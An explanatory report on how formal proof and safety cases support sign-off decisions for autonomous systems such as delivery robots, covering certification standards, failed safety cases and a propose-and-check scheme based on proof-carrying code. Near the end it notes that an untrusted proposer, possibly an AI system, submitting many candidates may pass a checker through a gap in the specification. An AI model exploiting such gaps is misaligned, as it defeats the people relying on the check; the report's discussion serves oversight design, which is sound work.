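# Formal verification and proof-based assurance for automated safety decisions in autonomous systems

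## What a safety sign-off decides and what a proof shows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, or a mathematical description of a machine, meets a precisely written requirement. Software checks the steps of such a proof and can often find them too. Autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and delivery robots choose their actions without a person supervising each one. Before such a system may operate, an accountable person or body has to decide that it is safe enough. This decision, called the sign-off, currently rests on expert judgement of test results, risk analyses and other evidence. What the decision consists of determines how much of it machine-checked proof could replace.

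### A permit for pavement robots

On 16 July 2026 the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) in Washington, DC, permitted Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics to deliver food by robot. For the first three months, each company may run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile (*District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices*, 2026). Both companies had already passed a field test of how their robots behave around pedestrians with disabilities. Under the standing conditions in DDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices*, robots must weigh no more than 90 pounds without cargo, travel no faster than 10 miles per hour, stay on sidewalks, crosswalks and alleyways, and always yield to pedestrians.

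An official who signs such a permit has to believe a good deal more than that the robot passed its test. Transportstyrelsen's *Kompletterande upplysningar för ansökan om tillstånd för försöksverksamhet med automatiserade fordon* (2023), the Swedish Transport Agency's guidance for anyone who wants to try automated vehicles on public roads, spells much of it out. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, report that the same agency granted the trial permit for Sweden's first unaccompanied fleet of delivery robots, which Starship Technologies began running in Stockholm in 2025. Put as beliefs, the agency's demands come to roughly this:

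- The application describes the machine that will really be on the street, with its limits and its connections to other systems.
- The applicant has found the ways the trial could hurt someone and has rated each for likelihood and severity, before and after countermeasures.
- Every countermeasure exists and works. For a technical fix the agency wants the documentation and the test results; for a safety driver, the training and the requirements the driver has to meet.
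- What risk remains leaves the route "at least as safe as today".
- The machine cannot act outside its technical limits without a driver's consent, and if consent does not come it puts itself into a safe state.

The agency checks some of this itself by watching the vehicle on its route before granting the permit. Where safety depends heavily on technical systems, it advises applicants to include an independent reviewer's opinion, because its own staff may find a complex system hard to judge.

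Some places have no such official. A British transport minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had not approved any pavement robot operation (Parallel Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026). Sheffield council's electoral manager found a robot depot by accident, according to the pedestrians' charity Living Streets.

### The vocabulary of the decision

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Living Streets gives the example of a robot programmed to stay on the pavement that meets a wheelchair user where there is no room to pass and no dropped kerb nearby. Nobody is hurt yet, but the wheelchair user is stuck and has no good way out. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is approved to operate. In Washington, these include being within the mapped zones and on sidewalks, crosswalks or alleyways.

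A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never exceed 10 miles per hour" is almost precise enough, but "Always yield to pedestrians" doesn't specify how near the pedestrian has to be, what counts as yielding, or what the robot should do if the pedestrian stops to wait for it. A model is a mathematical description of the system or its surroundings, and proofs are about models. A simple model of a delivery robot might include its position, speed and maximum rate of braking, but leave out ice.

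An assurance case gives the reasoning for the whole decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, and engineers call it a safety case when that property is safety. Under the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a convention for drawing such cases, the argument applies to "a defined application in a defined environment" (quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025). The top-level claim might be that these 25 robots are acceptably safe on these pavements. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, a code review or a proof, can support each one.

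A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter version of the method, requires the people who build a case to look for defeaters and record how they answered them. It also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. By that standard, DDOT's field test is weak evidence if a dangerous robot could also have passed it.

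### What a proof covers that a test does not

Suppose a delivery robot's software contains these two lines, where v is the speed in miles per hour that the route planner requests and the result goes to the motors:

```
if v > 10: v = 10
return v
```

The specification is that the result is never greater than 10. A tester sets v to 14, runs the program and gets 10. This shows that the program meets its specification when v is 14. If v is a 32-bit whole number, about 4.3 billion other inputs remain. A tester could try them all, but a program with two such inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, and real programs have thousands of inputs that arrive one after another.

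A proof can consider two cases. If v is greater than 10, the first line sets it to 10 and the program returns 10. If v is not greater than 10, the first line does nothing and the program returns v, which is already at most 10. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the result never exceeds 10 for any input, including inputs nobody thought of.

Proving properties of large programs by hand is impractical, so engineers use several kinds of tool. One is a model checker, which takes a property and a model, written as a set of states with rules for moving between them. It either confirms that no possible run of the model breaks the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that does. The counterexample is often the most useful result for a developer. Large systems are hard to check because each component multiplies the number of states in the model. *Engineering Reliable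 Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used model checking to check properties of the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a household robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire.

Theorem provers suit problems with too many states to enumerate. A theorem prover takes a statement, the definitions behind it and usually some guidance from a human expert. It returns either a proof in which it has checked every step or a list of goals still open. An open goal is one that nobody has proved yet, so the statement may still be true. Farrell and colleagues point to theorem proving for hybrid systems, which combine discrete software steps with continuous motion, as a way to reason precisely about low-level control.

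Automated solvers need less help. The most common kind, the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true, reports that none exist, or gives no answer if the problem is too hard. Engineers give it a formula that describes a violation of the property they want to prove. For the speed limiter, the formula would describe an input v for which the result is greater than 10. If the solver reports that no such input exists, that amounts to a proof that the result never exceeds 10.

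Abstract interpretation runs the program itself on ranges of values instead of single values, and returns a range that is guaranteed to contain everything the program can produce. For an unknown v, it finds that the result is at most 10, which is enough. It never misses a real violation of the properties it covers, but the range it returns can be too wide, so an engineer may have to work through many false alarms. For example, if x is between 0 and 10, a simple analysis of this kind puts x minus x between −10 and 10, because it doesn't track that both are the same x.

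### Rushby's distinction

According to Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, formal verification establishes that one formal model, typically of an implementation, is consistent with another, typically of a specification. This is one item of evidence in an assurance case. Other parts of the case have to establish that the first model matches the real implementation, that the second captures what people wanted, that the verified version is the one in use, that the tools are sound, and that the assumptions hold.

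The speed limiter can fail in each of these ways even though its proof is correct. The proof treated v as an ordinary number, but many programs store speeds in a format that also includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Testing whether that value is greater than 10 always gives false, so the first line lets it through and the motors receive a value that is not a speed. The specification also allows −50, which is not greater than 10, so a robot that reverses at 50 miles per hour complies. A later update might change one of the two lines. On a steep hill, the robot may roll faster than the speed its motors received.

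The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the limiter, it includes the model of numbers, the wording of the specification, the compiler that turns the two lines into machine code, the processor, the motors and the proof tool. Some tools shrink this list by producing a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small separate program, the proof checker, can examine step by step. The checker's verdict might then be allowed to settle a decision.

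Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, treats the same subject from the perspective of software engineering. A need in the world leads to a requirement, the requirement to a specification for the machine, and the specification to code, and each step needs its own justification. Shaw considers the step from requirement to specification particularly hard, because whoever checks it has to understand both the world and the machine. Her example comes from Nancy Leveson. A computer controlled a chemical reactor under the rule "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The computer had just opened a valve to let in more catalyst when it detected a fault. The system engineers had meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers had understood software values such as the valve setting. The valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.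 A proof that the program kept its settings fixed after a fault would still have succeeded.

Sometimes the translation is faithful but the requirement itself is wrong. In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor, which seems to have been faulty both times. While the investigations were still under way, Rushby judged that the software had, as far as anyone knew, met its requirements, and that the faults lay in the conception and design of MCAS.

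The proof is still useful because it removes one doubt, about how the code behaves on inputs nobody tried, which is the doubt that testing is least able to resolve.

### Releasing, changing, acting

A proof could enter at any of three decisions, and they make different demands on it.

Releasing a system means approving it for use in its operational design domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo does this. Each approval covers one configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a specified use. Reviewers assess it against twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates compared with a human benchmark, compliance with the rules of the road, and how often the car becomes stranded. The Waymo team argues that no single method covers enough, and that nobody can yet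 combine the risks from such different sources into one number. To replace the whole review, a proof would have to cover every situation the car might meet in its domain, but it would have to show much less to replace the assessment of one criterion or part of one.

Approving a change is a narrower decision about which reasons for the old approval still hold for the new version. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists new software, a wider operational design domain and the removal of the trained human operator as changes that require the company to establish safety again. DDOT faces such a decision when Serve or Coco asks for a larger zone or more robots after the first three months. Small changes matter too. Shaw gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, which brought down 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 by sending out a flawed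 configuration file. In her paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night.

The decision to permit an action happens while the machine is running. A run-time monitor checks conditions during operation, and if a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as stopping. In a simulated warehouse example from Farrell and colleagues, a monitor checked the distance between a human worker and a robot hanging from an overhead gantry. Transportstyrelsen usually takes three to six months to handle an application, and often more than a year, whereas a monitor has a fraction of a second and no official is present. Its task is easier because it covers only the current situation, not every situation the machine might meet. But the monitor relies on sensors to detect that situation, and they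 may be wrong.

### What autonomy adds

Conventional software often has a person who can overrule it. DAISY, a hospital triage system among the case studies of Farrell and colleagues, suggests diagnoses, but a clinician makes the final judgement and can discard a bad suggestion. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision and control. Shaw concludes that the required confidence should rise as automation grows and failures become more serious. Under the Swedish guidance, an applicant whose automated system is not proven safe may rely on a driver to reduce the risk, given evidence that the driver can react in time. Without a driver, every risk that the driver was covering needs another countermeasure.

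The surroundings are also open-ended. On Södermalm, the Stockholm island where Starship's robots work, Pelikan and colleagues list snow, ice, darkness, narrow pavements, pushchairs, cyclists and tourists. Christmas-tree sellers also affected the robots' routes. A model of the street has to include assumptions about what people will do, and people do not always act as expected. Restricting the operational design domain makes the problem smaller, but someone then has to establish that the robot stays within it. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed systems are reliable only inside such limits.

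Learned components pose a different problem. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Solvers and abstract interpretation can prove statements about the numbers inside such a network. But there is no formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which would be the upper of Rushby's two models, so the lower model cannot be checked against it. Farrell and colleagues still count the specification of perception among the open problems. The speed limiter does not have this problem, because its proof assumes nothing about how a learned planner arrives at a number and so holds for any number the planner might request.

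## How safety-critical software is approved today

Aircraft, trains and nuclear reactors have relied on software for decades, and each industry has its own procedure for approving it. Most procedures are based on a standard, written by a committee of engineers, that sets out what a developer must do or show. Civil aviation uses DO-178C, published in 2011. European railways use EN 50716, which replaced two older standards in 2023. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for electronic systems in general, while UL 4600, first published in 2020, specifically covers self-driving vehicles. British defence and nuclear power rely more on a safety case, which military projects prepare under Defence Standard 00-56.

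| Field | Who writes the evidence | Who reviews it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (DO-178C) | Software supplier and aircraft manufacturer | Their own independent checkers, then the aviation authority or people it has authorised, often the manufacturer's employees | The authority, for the whole aircraft or engine |
| Rail (EN 50716) | Supplier | A verifier and a validator, then an independent assessor | National safety authority or the EU Agency for Railways |
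| Cars (ISO 26262) | Manufacturer and suppliers | For the most critical systems, an assessor outside the project's chain of command, possibly in the same company | The manufacturer; in Europe an authority also approves the vehicle type |
| Driverless vehicles (UL 4600) | Manufacturer | An independent assessor | The manufacturer, since the standard is voluntary |
| UK defence (00-56) | Contractor, with the ministry's project team | Independent safety auditor | A named official or officer who answers for the risk |
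| UK nuclear | Site operator | The operator's independent assessors and safety committee, then the Office for Nuclear Regulation | The operator, with the regulator's permission for major steps |

In every row of the table, the organisation seeking approval also writes the evidence, because hardly anyone else knows the system well enough. Outside reviewers usually read a sample of it and rely on the developer's checkers for the rest.

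### How much scrutiny a system gets

DO-178C bases the amount of work required on the worst effect a software failure could have. Before the software is written, safety engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped or malfunctioned. If a failure could be catastrophic, typically causing a crash with many deaths, the software is Level A and the developer must meet 71 objectives (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). Level B, for hazardous failures, has 69 objectives, Level C (major) has 62, and Level D (minor) has 26. Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. Someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the Level A objectives.

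Most of the objectives cover how the software is developed and checked from one document to the next. Developers refine the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into source code. A reviewer compares each new document with the one above it. Testers run the compiled program against both sets of software requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercised.

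For Level A, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a rule allows reverse thrust when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, the tests have to show this for both conditions. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. A neural network has no low-level requirements to trace or conditions to count in this way. A separate aviation standard, ARP6983, addresses machine learning.

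The developer first agrees on a plan with the authority. In the United States, the authority's staff or delegates then usually review the project at four stages, and at the end the developer submits a summary that lists any departures from the plan. The software does not receive a separate certificate.

People assign the hazard rating, and every later step depends on it. Meeting all the objectives for a software level does not correct a mistake in choosing that level. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control function in the two 737 MAX crashes, as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it.

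EN 50716 also grades software, from basic integrity up to level 4, but it puts more weight on named techniques. Its tables rate each technique at each level, for example as mandatory, highly recommended or not recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative, and the assessor has to accept the justification. EN 50128, one of the two standards that EN 50716 replaced, rated formal methods as highly recommended at the top two levels. Software on the Paris metro began relying on proof in the 1990s.

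Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). The sum of the scores effectively determines how strictly the function must be developed. A total of 10 means the strictest level, ASIL D, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. If engineers decide that a car meets a dangerous situation on a medium share of its journeys instead of a high one, exposure falls from 4 to 3 and the whole development drops a level. Controllability mostly concerns what a driver could do to avoid harm, so engineers will often have to assume the worst score for a driverless car.

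ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If a camera works perfectly but still misses a pedestrian against a low sun, the problem falls under ISO 21448. UL 4600 covers the driverless vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, but it lets the developer choose the design and the tests.

### Prescribed activities and safety cases

According to Rushby, early assurance was based on past accidents. Investigators studied the accidents, committees wrote down practices that would have prevented them, and developers documented that they had followed those practices. DO-178C is less rigid because it sets objectives and leaves developers some freedom in how to meet them. But it still gives no explicit reason why meeting 71 objectives should be enough.

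Rushby tried to recover the reason for one part, the review of high-level requirements. Two of its objectives together make up the main claim, that the software requirements correctly state everything the aircraft system needs and nothing else. The other five don't establish that claim, but he reads some of them as reasons to trust the review. For example, one objective is that the requirements be verifiable, and a reviewer is more likely to judge a requirement correctly if it is clear enough to verify. The committee presumably had such reasons in mind, but a developer who wants to use a new method has to guess them. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer explains how they meet the objectives, which is hard without knowing what each original method was for.

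DO-178C has a strong record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements for the software. That record comes from aircraft much like their predecessors, so it is weaker evidence for a machine that navigates a pavement autonomously.

A safety-case regime requires the developer or operator to argue that the system is safe. Britain extended this approach to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by British practitioners, recommends that a case state the limits within which it is valid, the criteria for acceptable performance, how the system compares with those criteria, and any known deficiencies. The case should inform decisions from the first concept until the system is retired.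 The guidance sets no single format, so two good cases for similar machines may look quite different, and a reviewer can't simply check a case against a list of objectives.

Many industries mix the two approaches. Railway signalling needs a safety case under EN 50129, and compliance with the separate software standard is part of the evidence. ISO 26262 requires a safety case as well as prescribed work. British nuclear inspectors expect two separate lines of support for important software, and someone still has to judge when the two together are enough. The first line is evidence that the developers followed excellent practice, and the second is an examination of the finished program by people who had no part in making it.

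### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe the parts of a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications sit beside the goals and strategies they concern. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another "in the context of". On paper each part has its own shape, but an indented list can carry the same information. Here is a case for the speed of a delivery robot that uses the two-line speed limiter:

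```
G1  GOAL: the robot never exceeds 10 mph on its permitted routes
    C1  CONTEXT: software version 3.1; zones mapped in the permit
    S1  STRATEGY: argue over each way the robot could go too fast
        J1  JUSTIFICATION: the hazard workshop found three ways

        G2  GOAL: the software never requests more than 10 mph
            A1   ASSUMPTION: the planner's speed is always a number
            Sn1  SOLUTION: proof of the speed limiter

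        G3  GOAL: the motors never exceed the requested speed
            Sn2  SOLUTION: test-bench report

        G4  GOAL: the robot never rolls above 10 mph on a slope
            (undeveloped)
```

A program can detect that nothing supports G4. In GSN, a small diamond marks such a goal as unfinished. A program could also check that the proof is for version 3.1.

The workshop may not have found every way the robot could go too fast. If a mechanic fits larger wheels, for example, the robot travels farther with each turn and can exceed 10 miles per hour even though the motors follow the software's commands exactly. Someone who knows robots has to think of that, and someone has to decide whether the test-bench report is good enough evidence for G3, given that the bench was probably dry and level.

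The proof in Sn1 is rigorous, but the diagram around it may not be. The notation also leaves room for disagreement. Rushby found that the exact meaning of some elements, including context, was undefined or disputed, so two teams could read a shared claim differently. Wei and colleagues say that checks of the engineering documents behind a case are often informal, manual and prone to error.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

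DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification in place of some reviews and tests. It most clearly saves work on individual functions. Testers would otherwise write test cases from each function's low-level requirements, run them and then look for code that no test had reached. A proof that the function meets those requirements for every permitted input can replace these tests.

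Airbus began doing this before the supplement existed. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how the company replaced unit tests, which exercise one function at a time, with what it calls unit proofs for some of the most safety-critical software on the A380 airliner and the A400M military transport. Designers wrote the low-level requirements of each function as logical formulas that specified what the function could assume about its inputs and what had to be true of its results. Caveat, a tool from France's atomic energy commission, then tried to prove from the C code that the results met these requirements whenever the inputs met the assumptions.

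A developer who takes this route still has a good deal to do under DO-333:

- People still have to review the formulas.
- The developer has to justify the method as sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. The tool itself needs qualification, a documented demonstration that it can do the job for which the developer relies on it.
- Every assumption in the proof needs a justification. For the limiter, this would include the assumption that v is a number.
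- A proof about source code does not automatically hold for the compiled program. The developer has to show that the compiler preserved the property, or verify the compiled code by other means.
- Some tests still have to run on the actual computer, to find problems in the way software and hardware work together.

Measuring test coverage helps developers find code that no requirement calls for, but a proof can miss such code. For example, a proof that the limiter returns at most 10 would still succeed if the function also switched off the headlights. DO-333 therefore also requires developers who replace tests with proofs to show that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where it should, and that no unexplained code remains.

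Airbus continued to run integration tests of the assembled program on the aircraft's computer. The unit proofs removed the need to judge whether testers had chosen enough cases for each function. The same people as before remained responsible for the hazard rating, the requirements and the final decision on the aircraft.

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first worldwide rules for approving fully automated driving systems, in two texts with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty in which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs'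 *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the second text and three countries abstained.

Neither text had the force of law on the day of the vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about a month away, but the legal notice for No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives a different timetable. Governments have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation becomes law for those that did not object at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. The global regulation entered the treaty's registry on the day of the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country is expected to start its own process for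 adopting all or part of such a text into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

China has issued its own mandatory standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, and a Chinese representative had told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

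The manufacturer must present a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, audited by outsiders, for finding and handling risks from development until after the vehicles are in use. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority, or a technical service working for it, would verify among other things that the company's safety policy includes evidence of commitment to safety. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant incidents to the authorities.

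According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict tests with a pass mark. This is unsurprising given how the requirements are worded. The draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' association, quoted in its comments to NHTSA requires an automated driving system (ADS) to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Neither requirement could be given to a proof tool as written. The proposed guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and presumes no single approach to be better than the others.

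The carmakers supported the global regulation but objected that much of it depends on judgement. The draft required manufacturers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many scenarios would be sufficient. It also called for an independent review of the safety case without specifying the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer could be an employee. The carmakers argued too that no authority yet had the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the draft proposed. They have an interest in lighter review, but they are right that the text leaves these points open, and a driverless car's approval may depend on them.

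Governments began working on unresolved problems within months. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that identified requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A Japanese paper raised the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident when one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October.

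### How reliable the reviewers are

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated how it was produced. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) is still the most detailed public account of a failed safety case.

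BAE Systems wrote the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence managed it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make clear to its customer how many there were. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from a hot-air duct, the probable source of ignition in the accident, as tolerable.

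Software could have rejected a case with that many open hazards, just as it could reject the robot's case for its undeveloped goal. But once someone had marked the duct "tolerable", the same software would not have detected a problem. Anyone who went to look could have found the facts about the duct, but the paperwork gave people a reason not to look.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety arguments, two about air traffic and one about a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They found faulty reasoning in all three and built a catalogue of fallacies, such as circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. The sample was small, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as a fallacy. The study shows that faulty reasoning reached publication, but not that any of the systems was unsafe, because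 a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and start early enough to change the design. She also points out that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. She contrasts safety cases with SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE relies on strict technical requirements, objective evidence and repeated audits, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it.

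Controlled experiments on people who review safety arguments are rare, but researchers have tested related skills. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 74 programmers, 32 of them professionals, look for faults in programs by reading the code or by testing it. On average they found about half the faults, which suggests that relying on a single reader is risky. Careful review still has value, since the professionals found more faults by reading the code than by either of the two testing methods. But the programs were short, and the participants knew there were faults to find.

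Rating risks is even harder. In the European ASSURANCE project, which Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues summarised in 2002, seven teams of experienced analysts separately assessed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often a given accident would occur differed by orders of magnitude. Although aircraft and cars differ from chemical plants, their hazard ratings also depend on experts' estimates of likelihood.

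Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and plainer, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that claims still waiting for evidence must not become self-fulfilling, and tells authors to look for counter-evidence. Its guidance includes a paper on arguments that set out objections as well as support, much as Assurance 2.0 requires.

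The best answer to Leveson from supporters of safety cases is that standards also rest on arguments, but these are unwritten. Greenwell could find fallacies in the three safety cases because their reasoning was written down. A fallacy in the thinking behind a checklist is much harder to find, and people who fill in checklists can be just as biased as people who write safety cases. This answer would be stronger if someone had compared accident rates under the two approaches. Leveson's submarine example is also inconclusive, because one well-funded military programme differs from commercial industries in many other ways.

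Rushby shares the worry about confirmation bias and wants to keep the logic of a case separate from its subject matter. If the conclusion follows logically from the premises, reviewers who accept the premises have to accept the conclusion, so they can spend their time on whether the premises are true. This works for deductive steps, such as the two cases in the proof of the speed limiter. Most steps in a safety case are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim likely but doesn't guarantee it. Rushby found no generally agreed method for assessing inductive steps.

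## Choosing which decisions a proof checker may take

A proof checker cannot determine whether a proof's premises are true or how strongly a test report supports a claim. People can therefore leave a decision to it only if they have already made those judgements, and only while the judgements still apply.

### Propose and check

The arrangement separates whoever wants something from whatever decides on it. A proposer wants to install a program or carry out an action. It may be a supplier, an engineer in a hurry or an AI system, and nobody has to trust it. Before the first proposal arrives, the person or body responsible for the sign-off fixes a specification and a model and stores them where the proposer can't change them. Each decision then takes four steps:

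1. The proposer submits the program or action together with a proof certificate.
2. The checker works out from the submission itself what has to be true for it to meet the stored specification under the stored model.
3. The checker goes through the certificate to see whether it proves exactly that statement.
4. The checker accepts the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person.

If the proposer could choose the statement in step 2, it could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. The checker rejects a proposal when the certificate contains a faulty step or proves something about a different program. A safe program can come with a faulty proof, so rejection doesn't show that the program is dangerous, and the proposer may try again. Referral is for proposals that would need a different specification or model from the stored one.

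George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University devised the core of this method for operating systems and called it proof-carrying code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) considers a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, that has to run code from untrusted sources. Its main examples are packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network data to pass to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty one there could corrupt the whole machine.

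The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy for packet filters. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. It must also leave certain registers unchanged. A fixed procedure turns the filter's code into a logical formula. If the formula can be proved, no run of the code breaks the policy. The filter's author finds a proof and sends it with the code. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it receives and checks the proof against it.

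Tampering with the code in transit usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the altered code and proof still pass the check, the code is safe. The kernel therefore doesn't need to verify who wrote the filter.

Necula and Lee tested four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and the kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check it. The checker was about five pages of C. After one check, each filter ran at full speed, about ten times faster than under the standard method of the time, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran.

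The packet-filter policy covered only memory and termination, so a filter that discarded every packet would have passed. Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that whoever runs the code must still trust the checker's implementation and the soundness of the policy. In *Proof Carrying Code*, the European research project Mobius recommends the technique for systems whose trusted software keeps changing through fixes and updates, as a delivery robot's does.

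### Two updates to a delivery robot

Suppose a city has approved a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, about 4.5 miles per hour. The stored specification requires that the speed sent to the motors never exceeds 2 metres per second and that the braking routine always runs on time, whatever the rest of the software is doing. The stored model describes the robot's weight, brakes, sensors and computer. Engineers have measured the robot's stopping distance, and a person has accepted that distance for the city's pavements.

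The first update replaces only the route planner, so the speed limiter's proof still holds. The certificate also has to show that the new planner cannot write to the memory of the limiter or the braking routine, and cannot hold the processor for longer than its share. These requirements closely resemble the packet-filter policy. The checker confirms the proof and accepts the update without human review.

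The new planner may still choose worse routes, perhaps past a school at closing time. Whoever writes the specification must decide beforehand whether a bad route is only a nuisance or whether the specification needs a rule about routes, such as a list of permitted streets.

The second update raises the top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second. The developer changes one number in the limiter and supplies a correct proof that the result never exceeds 3. But the stored specification has a limit of 2, and the reviewer accepted the stopping distance for that speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it more than doubles. The checker cannot determine whether that is acceptable on a crowded pavement, so it refers the update to reviewers. The change would still comply with the speed limit in a permit like Washington's, since 3 metres per second is under 7 miles per hour and the limit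 there is 10. If reviewers approve the higher speed after new tests, they store a new specification, and later planner updates can pass automatically again.

A developer might also raise the limit without disclosing it and submit the changed code as a planner update with the old certificate. The checker would derive the statement to be proved from the changed code, find that the old proof doesn't prove it, and reject the update.

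### Conditions for handing a decision over

People must be able to state the requirement precisely, and the statement must include everything they care about in that decision. Instructions to a colleague can be looser because a colleague will usually ask about an odd gap in the wording. An automated proposer that submits thousands of candidates will eventually submit one that passes the check because of such a gap.

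People also have to be able to test the model. Engineers can measure a robot's braking on dry paving, wet leaves and cobbles, and compare the results with the value in the model, both before and after approval. Nobody can run a comparable test on a model of everything a pedestrian might think or do.

The robot needs a safe fallback for when the checker doesn't accept an update or action. For an update, it keeps the old version, which is usually safe, but not if the update fixes a dangerous fault. For an action, it can stop, though stopping halfway across a road may be more dangerous than continuing.

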